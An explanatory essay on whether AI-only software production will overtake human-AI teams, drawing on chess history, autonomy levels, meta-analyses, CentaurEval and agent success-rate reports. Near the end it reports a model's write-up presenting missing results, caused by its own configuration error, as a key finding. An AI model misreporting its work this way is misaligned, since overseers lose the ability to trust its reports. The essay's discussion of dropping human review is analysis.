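# Will AI working alone overtake human-AI teams in making software, and do falling token prices decide it?

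## What is being compared, and what would count as doing better?

For most of the history of software, people wrote the code themselves, and careful firms had somebody else read it before anyone relied on it. Large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, can now write code too, and most new software comes from people working with them. A smaller amount is made without any person writing or reading the code. Whether AI working alone will overtake human-AI teams is an open question, and the falling price of running the models may greatly affect the answer.

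In a human-AI team, a person and an AI system work on the same task, and the person can steer, correct or reject the AI's output. Such a team is also called a "centaur", a nickname from chess for a player who works with a computer. In AI-only production, no person writes, reviews or approves the code, though people may still set the goal.

### One page, made two ways

Suppose an online shop has no way for customers who forget their passwords to get back in, and wants a page for it.

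In the team version, an engineer types a few sentences of instruction to an agent, which is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it read files, write code and run tests. The software engineer Addy Osmani (2026), in *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, describes the loop as gathering context, taking an action, checking the result and repeating until some condition holds. Here the agent opens the shop's login code, finds the part that sends e-mail and proposes a plan. The engineer reads the plan and asks for two changes. The reset link should expire after an hour, and the page should show the same message whether or not an address belongs to a customer, because otherwise a stranger could use it to find out who shops there. The agent then writes the page and some tests, fixes what fails, and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the codebase that awaits acceptance.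 The engineer reads the diff, which shows the added and removed lines, sends one clumsy piece back and approves the rest. Customers get the page with the next release, which is the next version of the software that the shop issues to users.

Model providers bill for all of this by the token, the unit of text in which they measure use. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word, so a 300-word instruction is roughly 400 tokens. Running a trained model to get output is called inference (training it is a separate, earlier expense). Inference for the reset page will cost far more than the tokens in the page itself, because the agent also processes existing files, test results and the record of its own earlier steps. Reasoning models also produce working that the user never sees, which OpenAI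 counts as output tokens.

In the AI-only version, the shop's owner enters a one-sentence goal, or a run of customer complaints automatically puts the job in the queue. One agent expands the goal into a specification, a written description of what the software must do. Another writes the page. Others write tests and act as customers who have lost their passwords. A reviewing agent compares the result with a checklist, and any failures go back to the agent that wrote the page. Once every check passes, the system releases the page and monitors it for errors. Practitioners call this a software factory. The programmer Simon Willison reported in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026) that a team at the company StrongDM works under the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans".

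Nobody typed any code in either version, but in one of them an engineer raised two objections. Without the engineer, the expiring link and the uniform message have to come from the specification, the checks, or the model's default behaviour. The model may well include both, since they are common knowledge among web developers. But it can't account for a rule peculiar to this shop, such as wholesale customers having to reset by telephone, unless somebody has written it down where an agent will find it. Osmani's rule is to give an agent only as much autonomy as one can easily and reliably verify. This is a practitioner's judgement, and he offers no measurements for it. The disagreement is about this checking, because people who expect AI-only production to win mostly expect that machines can do it too.

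### Where "AI-only" begins

There are many arrangements between an engineer who types everything and a factory that nobody watches. In January 2026, Dan Shapiro, chief executive of the hardware company Glowforge, sorted them into levels modelled on the official American levels of driving automation. The names in the table come from Willison's summary, *The Five Levels* (there are six, because the count starts at zero). Some of the detail comes from a fuller retelling by the developer James Phoenix, *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence*.

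| Level | Shapiro's name | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Writes the code, and accepts or ignores the model's suggestions |
| 1 | Coding intern | Hands over small separate jobs, such as one test, and reviews all of the output |
| 2 | Junior developer | Works in step with the model and still reads every line |
| 3 | Developer | Mostly stops writing and reviews what the agents write |
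| 4 | Engineering team | Works on specifications and plans, leaves for hours, then checks whether the tests passed |
| 5 | Dark software factory | Supplies specifications; nobody reads the code |

The "dark" in the last of these names refers to a factory of the Japanese robot maker Fanuc, where robots do the work and don't need lights.

AI-only production begins just above level 4. At level 4 the code is already a black box, according to The Level 5 Engineer's *The Map I Didn't Know I Needed*, a newsletter by a working programmer. But a person still comes back, looks at the test results and decides whether to ship the software. That approval makes level 4 a human-AI team, though only barely. If the system shipped on its own whenever the tests passed, it would be AI-only, with very little else changed. Under this definition, a person who clicks "approve" on everything without reading it also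 counts as half of a team, so a poor result for "teams" may partly reflect people who contributed almost nothing.

The level also varies with the software. Phoenix reports working at level 4 on his own projects, where strict automatic checks catch most mistakes. He reports dropping back to level 2 in the same week, with the same model, on a client's old codebase where the tests were unreliable and much of the knowledge was in one person's head. This is one man's experience, but it is a good reason to distrust claims that a whole company or industry "is at" some level.

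The person's part in making software consists of several jobs: choosing the goal (customers should be able to get back into their accounts), writing the specification, steering the agent while it works, reviewing the code, approving the release, and answering for failures, such as strangers getting into customers' accounts. In AI-only production, people still choose the goal and answer for failures, but they don't steer, review or approve. Either people or an agent can write the specification. People may well write it in Shapiro's dark factory, while an agent wrote it in the password example.

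Building the checks is also part of the work, though it is easy to miss. Willison describes a team whose members never look at code and spend their time designing the system that tests it. The bill for any single change leaves out that labour, which could be most of the cost if it is spread over only ten changes but hardly matters over ten thousand.

### Better, faster or cheaper

"Outperform" has three meanings here, and an arrangement can do better on one and worse on another. It may produce better software, which does what it should, resists attack and is easy to change later. It may work faster, measured from request to release, including any time the work waits for someone to look at it. Or it may cost less per accepted result, which is the total spending on attempts and checks divided by the number of results good enough to use. This cost can be high even when each attempt is cheap,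 if most attempts fail.

Some invented figures for the shop show how AI alone can be cheaper and faster than a team but let through more faults. Each attempt at a small change by agents working alone costs $4, and 80 attempts in 100 pass the checks, so an accepted change costs $5. The team spends the same $4 on tokens plus $46 of an engineer's time and gets every change through, at $50 each. The agents finish within the hour, while the team's change waits until the engineer is free the next day. If customers run into faults in 4 of every 100 accepted AI-only changes, against 1 in 100 for the team, then over 100 changes the shop pays $4,500 extra for the team and avoids three faults, or $1,500 per fault. That is far too much to pay to avoid a misplaced button, but probably a bargain if the fault is a reset link that lets a stranger into other people's accounts.

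Both sides could quote these figures truthfully and claim to have won.

### Augmentation and synergy

Saying that a human-AI team does better can also mislead, because it depends on what the team is compared with. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish augmentation, where the team does better than the person alone, from synergy, where the team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

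They illustrate the gap with an earlier experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's answer 69%. The AI's help made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the AI alone. For identifying birds in photographs, the figures were 81% for people, 73% for the AI and 90% together, which is synergy.

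A typical productivity study of the hotel reviews would have compared people with and without the AI, found a gain of 14 percentage points, and recommended the tool. That recommendation would have been correct, but the study would not have shown that removing the people would have added another four points. Most research on AI in programming makes the same comparison. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) sums up the question behind existing user studies as "Does AI make developers faster?" Even a good experiment on that question doesn't establish whether the developer should be involved at all.

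Most experiments on people working with generative AI don't measure how well the AI does alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pools 451 peer-reviewed experiments covering all kinds of tasks, and only 54 of them included that measurement, accounting for 171 of the 1,955 measured effects. Across the full set, teams beat people working alone by about half a standard deviation (Hedges' g = 0.53, where g is the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread of scores). In the 54 experiments that also measured the AI alone, teams did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = -0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.52 to -0.18). Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that these 54 experiments may be unusual, and an average over so many different tasks supports few conclusions about software. But because teams came out ahead on one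 comparison and behind on the other, a study that only compares people with and without AI is not evidence that teams beat AI alone.

Augmentation is still the right thing to measure where law, ethics or safety requires a person in the process, because AI alone isn't an option there.

### Centaur evaluations and time horizons

By contrast, tests of AI models usually measure the AI alone and leave out the team. In *Position*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) proposed that researchers make more use of "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. Such a test has to specify who the person is, what training they get, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to score the outcome, including any limits on tokens and time.

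The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's project page, *AI should not be an imitation game*, treats performance as a function of two inputs, Y = f(K, L), where K is the token budget and L is minutes of human time. It recommends publishing three numbers for each model: f(0, L) for the person alone, f(K, 0) for the AI alone, and f(K, L) for the team. In this notation, augmentation means the team outperforms the person alone, f(K, L) > f(0, L), and synergy means it outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone, f(K, L) > max[f(0, L), f(K, 0)]. Studies that compare people working with and without AI measure the first and third numbers. Ordinary AI benchmarks measure the second, generally on different tasks with different scoring, so one can't simply combine results from the two literatures.

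Token prices matter here because a firm that drops the person can spend the saved wage on more tokens, so holding K fixed is a little unfair to AI alone. If a token costs p and a minute of the person's time costs w, the same money buys the AI-only arrangement K + wL/p tokens, and the comparison at equal cost is f(K + wL/p, 0) against f(K, L). Half an hour of an engineer's time at $60 an hour costs as much as 6 million tokens at $5 per million, or 12 million if the price halves. The extra tokens help only if f keeps rising as K grows. More attempts will help if the checks can tell a good attempt from a bad one, but they may not help at all if no check covers expiring links.

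Centaur evaluations remain rare. Studies with people cost more, take longer and are harder to reproduce than automatic tests, and many machine-learning teams have little experience of designing experiments. Advocates of centaur evaluations want them to encourage AI that works with people, as well as to improve measurement. Haupt says on the project's page that by testing AI only on human tasks "We self-inflict automation on our society unnecessarily", and *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues that the need for AI that works with people outweighs the difficulty of changing how the field tests it. Researchers can use the method without sharing that aim, because a centaur evaluation that included all three numbers would show a lead for AI alone as readily as a lead for the team.

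The best-known measure of what agents can do tests AI working alone. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research organisation METR, defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which METR expects the agent to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to do many of the tasks while being timed, runs the agent several times on each task, and fits a curve of success against human time. In its simplest form the curve is P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where P is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time, b sets how steeply success falls as t grows, and h is the horizon, the human time at which the agent succeeds half the time.

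A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though people often misread it as how long the agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They also fail half of their attempts at tasks as long as their time horizon, so one can't safely hand over every shorter job. METR (2026) cautions that some work, where errors are serious and hard to detect, needs a success rate of 98% or more before automating it is worthwhile. The tasks have clearer instructions than most jobs and are scored automatically, and the experts who attempt them have little prior context, like a new hire rather than someone who has maintained the same code for years. None of the tasks involves back-and-forth with a person, so a time horizon doesn't directly measure what the same agent would achieve working with an engineer.

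## Does a person still help once the machine is the stronger player?

Chess has a long public record of games played by people alone, machines alone and teams of both. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and within about ten years nobody could compete with a good chess program, called an engine, on a home computer. People still played alongside engines, and for a surprisingly long time their help improved the results.

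### Amateurs with three computers

In 1998, in León, Spain, Kasparov played a match against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in which each could consult a computer during the game. He called this Advanced Chess. Kasparov recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (The New York Review of Books, 2010) that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. With computers they tied 3–3, because the machine made up for Topalov's weaker calculation. Both players had computer help, so the match couldn't show whether a human-computer team beats an engine alone.

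Freestyle chess tournaments could test whether a person still helps a stronger machine. Entrants could use any help they liked, so an engine playing by itself might face a grandmaster with a laptop. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the 2005 event and its $10,000 first prize. They were rated 1685 and 1381, ordinary club standard, while most grandmasters are rated above 2500. Kasparov's conclusion, repeated ever since, was that weak players with machines and a good process beat both a strong computer alone and strong players with machines and a worse process.

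The winners described their process in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They had three ordinary computers, one borrowed from Cramton's father, and mainly used two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. For each move they picked about three candidates, based on experience or agreement between the engines, and divided the analysis between them. When one of them found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations. They knew how each engine tended to evaluate certain kinds of position, and that an engine misses whatever lies beyond the number of moves it searches, which is called the horizon effect.

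Much of the work came before the game. In the decisive win over the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, Stephen chose an opening he had tried out in hundreds of engine games and played a sixteenth move he had found in a correspondence game. At move 23, nearly every engine ranked a quiet pawn move first, but the pair played a queen move because it made Dobrov misplace his queen. A few moves later, they continued with their plan even though Fritz rated Dobrov's position slightly better.

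It was one tournament, and the pair had nearly lost an earlier match. Two years later their account finished 54th of 112 in a freestyle qualifier. That is respectable for two club players, but it doesn't suggest they had found a process others couldn't match.

### Teams against engines alone

By the June 2007 qualifier for the Freestyle chess tournament, about half of the entrants were letting their engines play automatically. Nickel (2007), in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, reported that an engine playing alone came first. The winning entry, Mission Control, was a copy of the program Rybka running on 32 processors. Five of the ten entrants who qualified were engines playing alone, and no grandmaster qualified.

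In the final, however, a team led by Vasik Rajlich, the author of Rybka, won with 6 points from 9 games, according to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007). Three more teams finished half a point behind, and Mission Control came sixth with 4 points. In the first round, one of those teams steered Mission Control into a sharp opening line, left its stored opening moves with a fairly new idea, and set up a sacrifice that was too deep for the engine to see when it mattered. Mission Control resigned after 26 moves.

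The label "team" was applied loosely, though. One of the three runners-up let its engine play seven of its nine games, and another had played most of the qualifier as an engine alone. Nine games each is also a small sample.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, studied far more games for *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013). He collected 4,374 performances of at least 100 moves each, 850 of them from the eight freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008. He compared the freestyle performances with 849 by engines alone in the same years, half from international computer championships and half from long test matches run by a group called CEGT. He used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to evaluate every move. He measured how often a player chose Stockfish's first choice, the average error per move, and the same error scaled for how lopsided the position already was.

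With two groups of equal size, chance would give each about half of the top places. On matching Stockfish's moves, freestyle players took 8 of the top 10, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On the two error measures they took slightly less than half, because the CEGT engines did so well. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the teams, since those engines had two hours for their first 40 moves, while most freestyle games allowed an hour plus 15 seconds a move. An earlier version of the study evaluated moves with Rybka 3. Regan worried that this could have inflated the teams' results, because many of them had used older versions of Rybka, so he switched to Stockfish. The teams still led in matching moves.

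Teams found the best move more often than engines did, but they didn't clearly lose less per move. The people contributed, but less than the story of the two amateurs suggests.

The advantage of adding a person also lasted, at least until 2014, 17 years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. That year, thirty invited players, some of them specialists in pure computer chess, competed for two months in what Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, called arguably the strongest computer chess tournament ever. The Englishman Anson Williams and his helpers won it by a point, as The Week in Chess reported in *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*.

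### When the wins dried up

Later evidence comes from correspondence chess, where players have days for each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, so practically every serious competitor is a person with a computer. In the world championship final, 17 players each play all the others once, for a total of 136 games. The Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) publishes counts of the results.

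| Final | White wins | Draws | Black wins | Decisive games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29th | 8 | 123 | 5 | 13 |
| 30th | 6 | 127 | 3 | 9 |
| 31st | 12 | 121 | 3 | 15 |
| 32nd | 7 | 119 | 10 | 17 |

The small rise in decisive games in the 32nd final came mostly from the last-placed player, who lost 13 of his 16 games. The other 16 players produced at most four wins in their 120 games against each other. Losses were more common a few years earlier. In ICCF's table of the *World Championship 24 Final*, which ran from 2009 to 2012, the bottom two players lost 14 games between them, three of those by default. That is more than all the players together lost in ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*, where the last-placed player scored 6.5 points out of 16.

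Chess is very probably a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so once both sides have an engine that almost never errs, the games will be drawn whether the people are highly skilled or contribute nothing. Draws alone therefore don't show how much a person adds, since the person might be improving the moves slightly without ever turning a draw into a win. Finding out would require matching teams against the same engines playing alone, preferably from positions where one side starts at a disadvantage.

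An account of the work itself is more informative here. Jon Edwards won the 32nd championship, and in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) he was frank about how. He finished with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. (Hans Berliner won the fifth championship, in the 1960s, with a score of plus 12.)

Edwards used to win by research. In one game he reached a position where a published opening book recommended a move that led to an extra pawn. Engines of the time also rated the move highly, but the resulting endgame was a dead draw. He found a different move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the engines to calculate. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a new twelfth move that he describes as "human inspired and computer confirmed". ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, an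 interview about a 2018 collection of games, also maintained that person and engine still worked out openings together.

Most of those opportunities disappeared when engines began using neural networks. Edwards thinks the main remaining hope is slow manoeuvring in blocked positions. He tried it in the final against Sergey Osipov, with a four-step plan to lure a pawn down the board. It took him 37 moves to get the pawn to the right square for the third step. He believed he could force the next advance, but only by going more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The rules let a player claim a draw after 50, and the game was drawn at move 119.

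### From chess to software

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in February 2026 that software was in its centaur phase, which might be "very brief". Richard Marmorstein replied in *Software's Centaur Era* (May 2026) that software hadn't reached that phase yet, and that centaurs lasted a long time in chess.

Marmorstein is right about the chess. Sixteen years separate the León match from the 2014 tournament, and Edwards was still finding moves that engines had missed in 2017. How long the phase lasted depends on when it began. It lasted at least 17 years counting from Deep Blue, but perhaps little more than ten counting from about 2005, when engines became permanently stronger than the best humans. The writer Gwern Branwen went further than Amodei. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reports his view that no useful combination of person and machine will last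 more than ten years, because the person soon becomes a liability.

People disagree about whether software is in the phase partly because they define the phase differently. If it includes any period when teams do best, software could have entered it as soon as models became useful to programmers. If it starts only when the machine alone is stronger than a good person alone, as in the later freestyle tournaments, software may not have reached it yet, and evidence from chess can't settle whether it has.

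The length of the centaur era in chess doesn't carry over well to software either. The partnership stopped being useful in chess because engines stopped making mistakes that people could catch. That took a couple of decades with the chess engines of the time, and it could take much less with models that improve faster. Amodei's "very brief" is therefore compatible with a long centaur era in chess, though chess isn't evidence for it.

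A commenter on Gwern's view objected that one can't easily generalise from games like chess, with limited options and full information, to all human work. Gwern replied that in that case Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen shouldn't have been telling people to do so. That complaint is fair, because anyone who cited the 2005 amateurs as proof that people would always have a place has to accept the correspondence results too.

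Chess still differs from software in important ways. Its rules are fixed, so an engine can play millions of games against itself and learn from every result. Software has to work with payment services, browsers and old databases that change without warning. Some parts of software are more like chess, such as a sorting routine, whose output is clearly right or wrong and which a program can check on millions of cases. For that kind of work, the arguments for keeping a person involved look as weak as they now do in correspondence chess.

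Chess also has fixed rules for who wins, whereas software has to meet a client's requirements. An agent could not find the online shop's rule for wholesale customers by searching the login code behind its password page. Somebody has to find out what the shop needs and notice when the written specification gets it wrong. An agent might do this by asking the owner, but the owner would still be supplying the knowledge, though perhaps in five minutes instead of an afternoon.

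One difference between freestyle chess and software favours AI working alone. A freestyle player has to beat an opponent, so even a tiny improvement in the moves may be worth a weekend of two people's time. A shop only needs a web page that works, so if the agent's version is good enough, a slightly better one from a team may not be worth an engineer's wage.

### When correcting the machine makes things worse

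Whether a stronger machine still benefits from a person comes down to a short calculation. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*. A reviewer fixes a share *r* of its errors, but also spoils a share *s* of its correct answers. The team is then right with probability *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*r*, and review improves on the AI alone only if

*r*(1 − *a*) > *s·a*.

If a reviewer fixes 40% of an AI's errors but spoils 5% of its correct answers, whether the reviewer helps depends on how often the AI is right. When the AI is right 80% of the time, the reviewer fixes 8 answers in 100 and spoils 4, a gain of 4 points. At 90%, the same reviewer fixes 4 and spoils 4.5, leaving the team half a point worse than the AI alone, because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to spoil. The break-even accuracy is *r*/(*r* + *s*), where *r* is the share of errors fixed and *s* is the share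 of correct answers spoiled. Here it is about 89%. If the AI reached 99%, this reviewer would have to spoil fewer than about one in 250 correct answers to help.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a closely related result. When the AI is more accurate than the person and the final decision always keeps any answer they share, the team is more accurate than either alone if and only if correct overrides of the AI outnumber mistaken ones. They then look at seven medical data sets in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and made a final decision. The last two columns below follow from their counts.

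| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Team | AI errors fixed (*r*) | Correct AI answers spoiled (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 11% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 63% | 10% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 42% | 5% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 39% | 10% |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 66% | 20% |
| Bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 49% | 16% |
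| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 29% | 17% |

Clinicians working with the AI beat both the clinicians alone and the AI alone in three tasks, and in all three the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI. On the knee scans, the radiologists lowered accuracy by 3 points even though they fixed two-thirds of the AI's errors. They also changed a fifth of its correct answers to wrong ones, and it had four times as many correct answers as errors.

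In the four tasks where the team fell short, Campagner and colleagues counted 1,339 cases in which clinicians kept a wrong diagnosis when the AI was correct, and only 169 in which they gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong AI answer. The larger problem was stubbornness, perhaps because everyone had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. Campagner and colleagues instead call the shortfall a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI wears down people's willingness to correct it.

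Code review usually runs in the opposite order. The engineer sees the agent's work first and may never form an independent view, so approving the agent's errors is probably the greater danger. The engineer can also run the code before changing it, which should keep *s* low. But a reviewer can fix one fault and introduce another in the same change, which can't happen in a diagnosis with only two possible answers.

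The simple condition also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a caught error would have cost *L* and spoiling a correct answer costs *c*, the condition becomes *r*(1 − *a*)*L* > *s·a·c*, before counting the reviewer's pay. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the reviewer from the example does net harm when *L* equals *c*. When *L* is ten times *c*, the benefit is nearly nine times the harm.

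These numbers all change as models improve. A stronger model's remaining errors may be harder for a person to see, as Edwards found with the newer engines, in which case *r* falls while *a* rises. Reviewers can also learn when to leave the machine's work unchanged, which lowers *s*.

### Experiments outside chess

The standard reference on how often teams achieve synergy is the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. On average, teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation (g = −0.23). Combining the two tended to help when the person was better alone and to hurt when the AI was. The medical table shows the same pattern in a much narrower range of work.

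Teaming up lowered performance on tasks that involved choosing between given options, but teams did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image. Writing software looks more like creating, and approving a pull request more like choosing, so these results don't give one clear prediction for programmers. Also, few of the experiments involved creating something.

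The studies end in June 2023, before agents could do much programming. Most of the AI systems in them only made recommendations, and participants often had little time to learn how they worked. But age alone doesn't make the result obsolete, because a later and larger pool of studies by the same three researchers also found that teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone.

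In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (2025), Berger and colleagues re-examined the experiments from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most had given participants no chance to learn from their results. Teams did relatively better in experiments where people were told after each case whether they had been right. Those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways, but the finding fits the chess example. Cramton and Stephen knew their engines' habits from long practice, in a game where a bad decision soon shows up on the board. An engineer who approves code with a subtle security hole, by contrast, may not learn of it for a year, if at all.

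A newer experiment found synergy in teams that included a language model. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 participants play a classroom game of ordering stock for a shop. Demand shifted, deliveries took time, and some orders never arrived. Each participant managed three products, each under a different arrangement. A standard ordering formula, a simple optimiser, was available throughout.

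| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model, advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| Language model with the formula, plus occasional guidance from a person | 0.464 |
| Person, advised by the language model and the formula | 0.534 |

The scores are profits on a common scale. To test for synergy, Baek and colleagues compared the team's score with the better of the person's and the AI's scores for each product. The team scored 0.534, about 10% above the 0.484 average of those better scores, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

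The people helped by correcting the language model's orders. The formula counted lost orders as still on their way and so ordered too little. The language model sometimes caught this error, but when it followed the formula, participants stepped in and ordered more. They also adjusted for sudden changes in demand and for the seasons in which people buy blazers. The same kinds of judgement made the language model better than the formula. Baek and colleagues conclude that person and model reasoned similarly but made different mistakes, which is what the override condition requires.

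On average, participants working with the AI clearly outperformed the better of the two working alone for only one of the three products. But Baek and colleagues estimate that at least 30% to 60% of participants, depending on the product, did better with the AI than either could have done alone. The paper used Gemini 3 Flash and other language models of its class, which are well behind those of late 2026. A stronger model might detect every lost order, which would eliminate this part of the human contribution.

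How the person took part made a large difference. Participants who had the final say on every order did better than the AI alone. When participants could only give strategic advice every four rounds while the AI placed the orders, the average score was 0.464, no better than the AI alone. In software, an engineer who only occasionally gives general instructions may likewise lose much of the benefit of checking each decision.

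## How well do agents build software alone, and how much does a person add?

Few experiments on programming have compared people alone, agents alone and teams of both on the same kind of task. CentaurEval, a benchmark that Luo and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, comes closest. Agents alone passed 0.67% of its tasks, people alone 18.89%, and people working with an agent 31.11%. This is a large synergy, but much of it comes from how Luo and colleagues chose the tasks.

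### Tasks that models had already failed

The 45 participants were students and recent graduates in computer science and related subjects, and all regularly used coding agents. Each had an hour for each of four tasks, two done without AI and two with GitHub Copilot, a popular coding assistant. The tasks came from 45 templates in software development, machine learning and data science. Tasks from the same template share an underlying problem but differ in details such as the company, the size of the data and the names of functions. To pass, a solution had to pass every hidden test, including tests of speed and memory use.

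Luo and colleagues also ran the agent without a participant, either with no human intervention or with a researcher who stepped in when the process broke down but gave no help with the problem. The agent figures below are for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the five models at working alone.

| Who does the task | Tasks passed | 95% confidence interval | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
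| Agent alone | 0.67% | 0.23–1.94% | 0.50 million |
| Agent, with a researcher fixing procedural failures | 2.89% | 1.70–4.88% | 0.52 million |
| Person alone | 18.89% | 12.1–28.2% | none |
| Person with agent | 31.11% | 22.5–41.3% | 2.20 million |

Participants solved 28 tasks in 90 attempts with the agent and 17 in 90 attempts without it. Chance would rarely produce such a gap (p = 0.007), but it is only 11 tasks. Most of it came from the harder tasks. The agent raised the number solved from 11 to 13 out of 30 on easy tasks, and from 2 to 7 out of 30 on hard ones. Luo and colleagues describe the teams' performance as stable across difficulty levels, which is generous given that their success rate fell from 43% on easy tasks to 23% on hard ones, though the rate for people alone fell much further, from 37% to 7%.

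The agent scored near zero because Luo and colleagues selected tasks that AI models almost always fail. They accepted a template only if a widely used commercial model failed at least 19 of 20 tasks made from it, and every leading model they tried failed at least 9 of 10. To make the templates this hard, they took fairly basic programming problems and added vague requirements, rules that appear only in diagrams, old code with little documentation, and industry-specific constraints. They also added tedious work and unfamiliar libraries so that people without AI would struggle to finish in time.

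CentaurEval shows that some programming tasks needed both a person and an agent, at least in 2025. It doesn't show how common such tasks are, because it excluded tasks that agents could do alone. For the same reason, the agents' near-zero score doesn't show how much they can do. A firm deciding whether it needs engineers would want to know what share of its ordinary work resembles these tasks. To find out, somebody would have to sample that work without first removing the tasks agents can do.

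The result still suggests that people added something that extra tokens would not have. The teams used more than four times as many tokens as the agent alone, but when Luo and colleagues counted how often at least one of ten attempts by the agent succeeded, the figure was only 3.11% of tasks. Ten attempts used about 5 million tokens, over twice what a team used, and the figure assumes that a successful attempt is always identified. On these tasks, spending an engineer's wage on more attempts would have achieved very little.

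About half of the participants (51%) said they had switched to a fundamentally different approach that the AI proposed, as did 12 of the 15 best performers. The agent therefore supplied some of the strategy, though the person still had to recognise a good proposal.

The study used the five models that Copilot's agent mode supported in late July 2025: Claude Sonnet 4 and 3.7, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 was released too late to be included. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, among others, and OpenAI has released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so the 0.67% comes from models several generations old. Luo and colleagues accept that whether a task needs a person depends on the agents available at the time, and they have published 450 fixed tasks on which anyone can run newer models. Updating the results for people working with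 agents would need a new study, because participants with a stronger agent would probably do better too.

### What agents finish without help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides more recent figures from real work. It estimates how often agents complete tasks for the company's researchers without human intervention. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

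The success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs a finished model and serves it to users. Serving code is closer to ordinary commercial software, since it has to be fast, fit into a large existing system and keep working for customers. An overall rate for "research tasks" could overstate or understate what agents can do for a web shop, depending on the mix of tasks.

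EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise doesn't measure capability alone. Researchers may have given agents harder jobs as they came to trust them, in which case the agents improved by more than the figures suggest. But if researchers learned which jobs suit an agent, part of the rise reflects better delegation.

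The 46% success rate and 54% failure rate also don't measure how much of the work needs a person. Some of the failures probably needed one sentence from the researcher, while others had to be redone from scratch. Someone also had to find out which tasks had failed. If that takes a minute per task, because a failed program crashes, a 54% failure rate is a nuisance. If it takes an hour of careful reading per task, checking ten two-hour tasks takes ten hours and saves about nine.

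Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its employees' regular work, including coding, data analysis, graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. By the standards it applies to its staff, Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that called for judgement.

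One of the failures was the kind that automatic checks easily miss. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. The code worked, but the write-up presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do, when a mistake in the set-up had caused them. A colleague who knew the subject would probably have been suspicious of the number straight away.

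The 65% also excludes chart-making, which Epoch removed from the test because Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. If a test drops each task once a model can do it, models will keep failing the test, no matter how much work they have taken over. CentaurEval has the same bias, but stronger.

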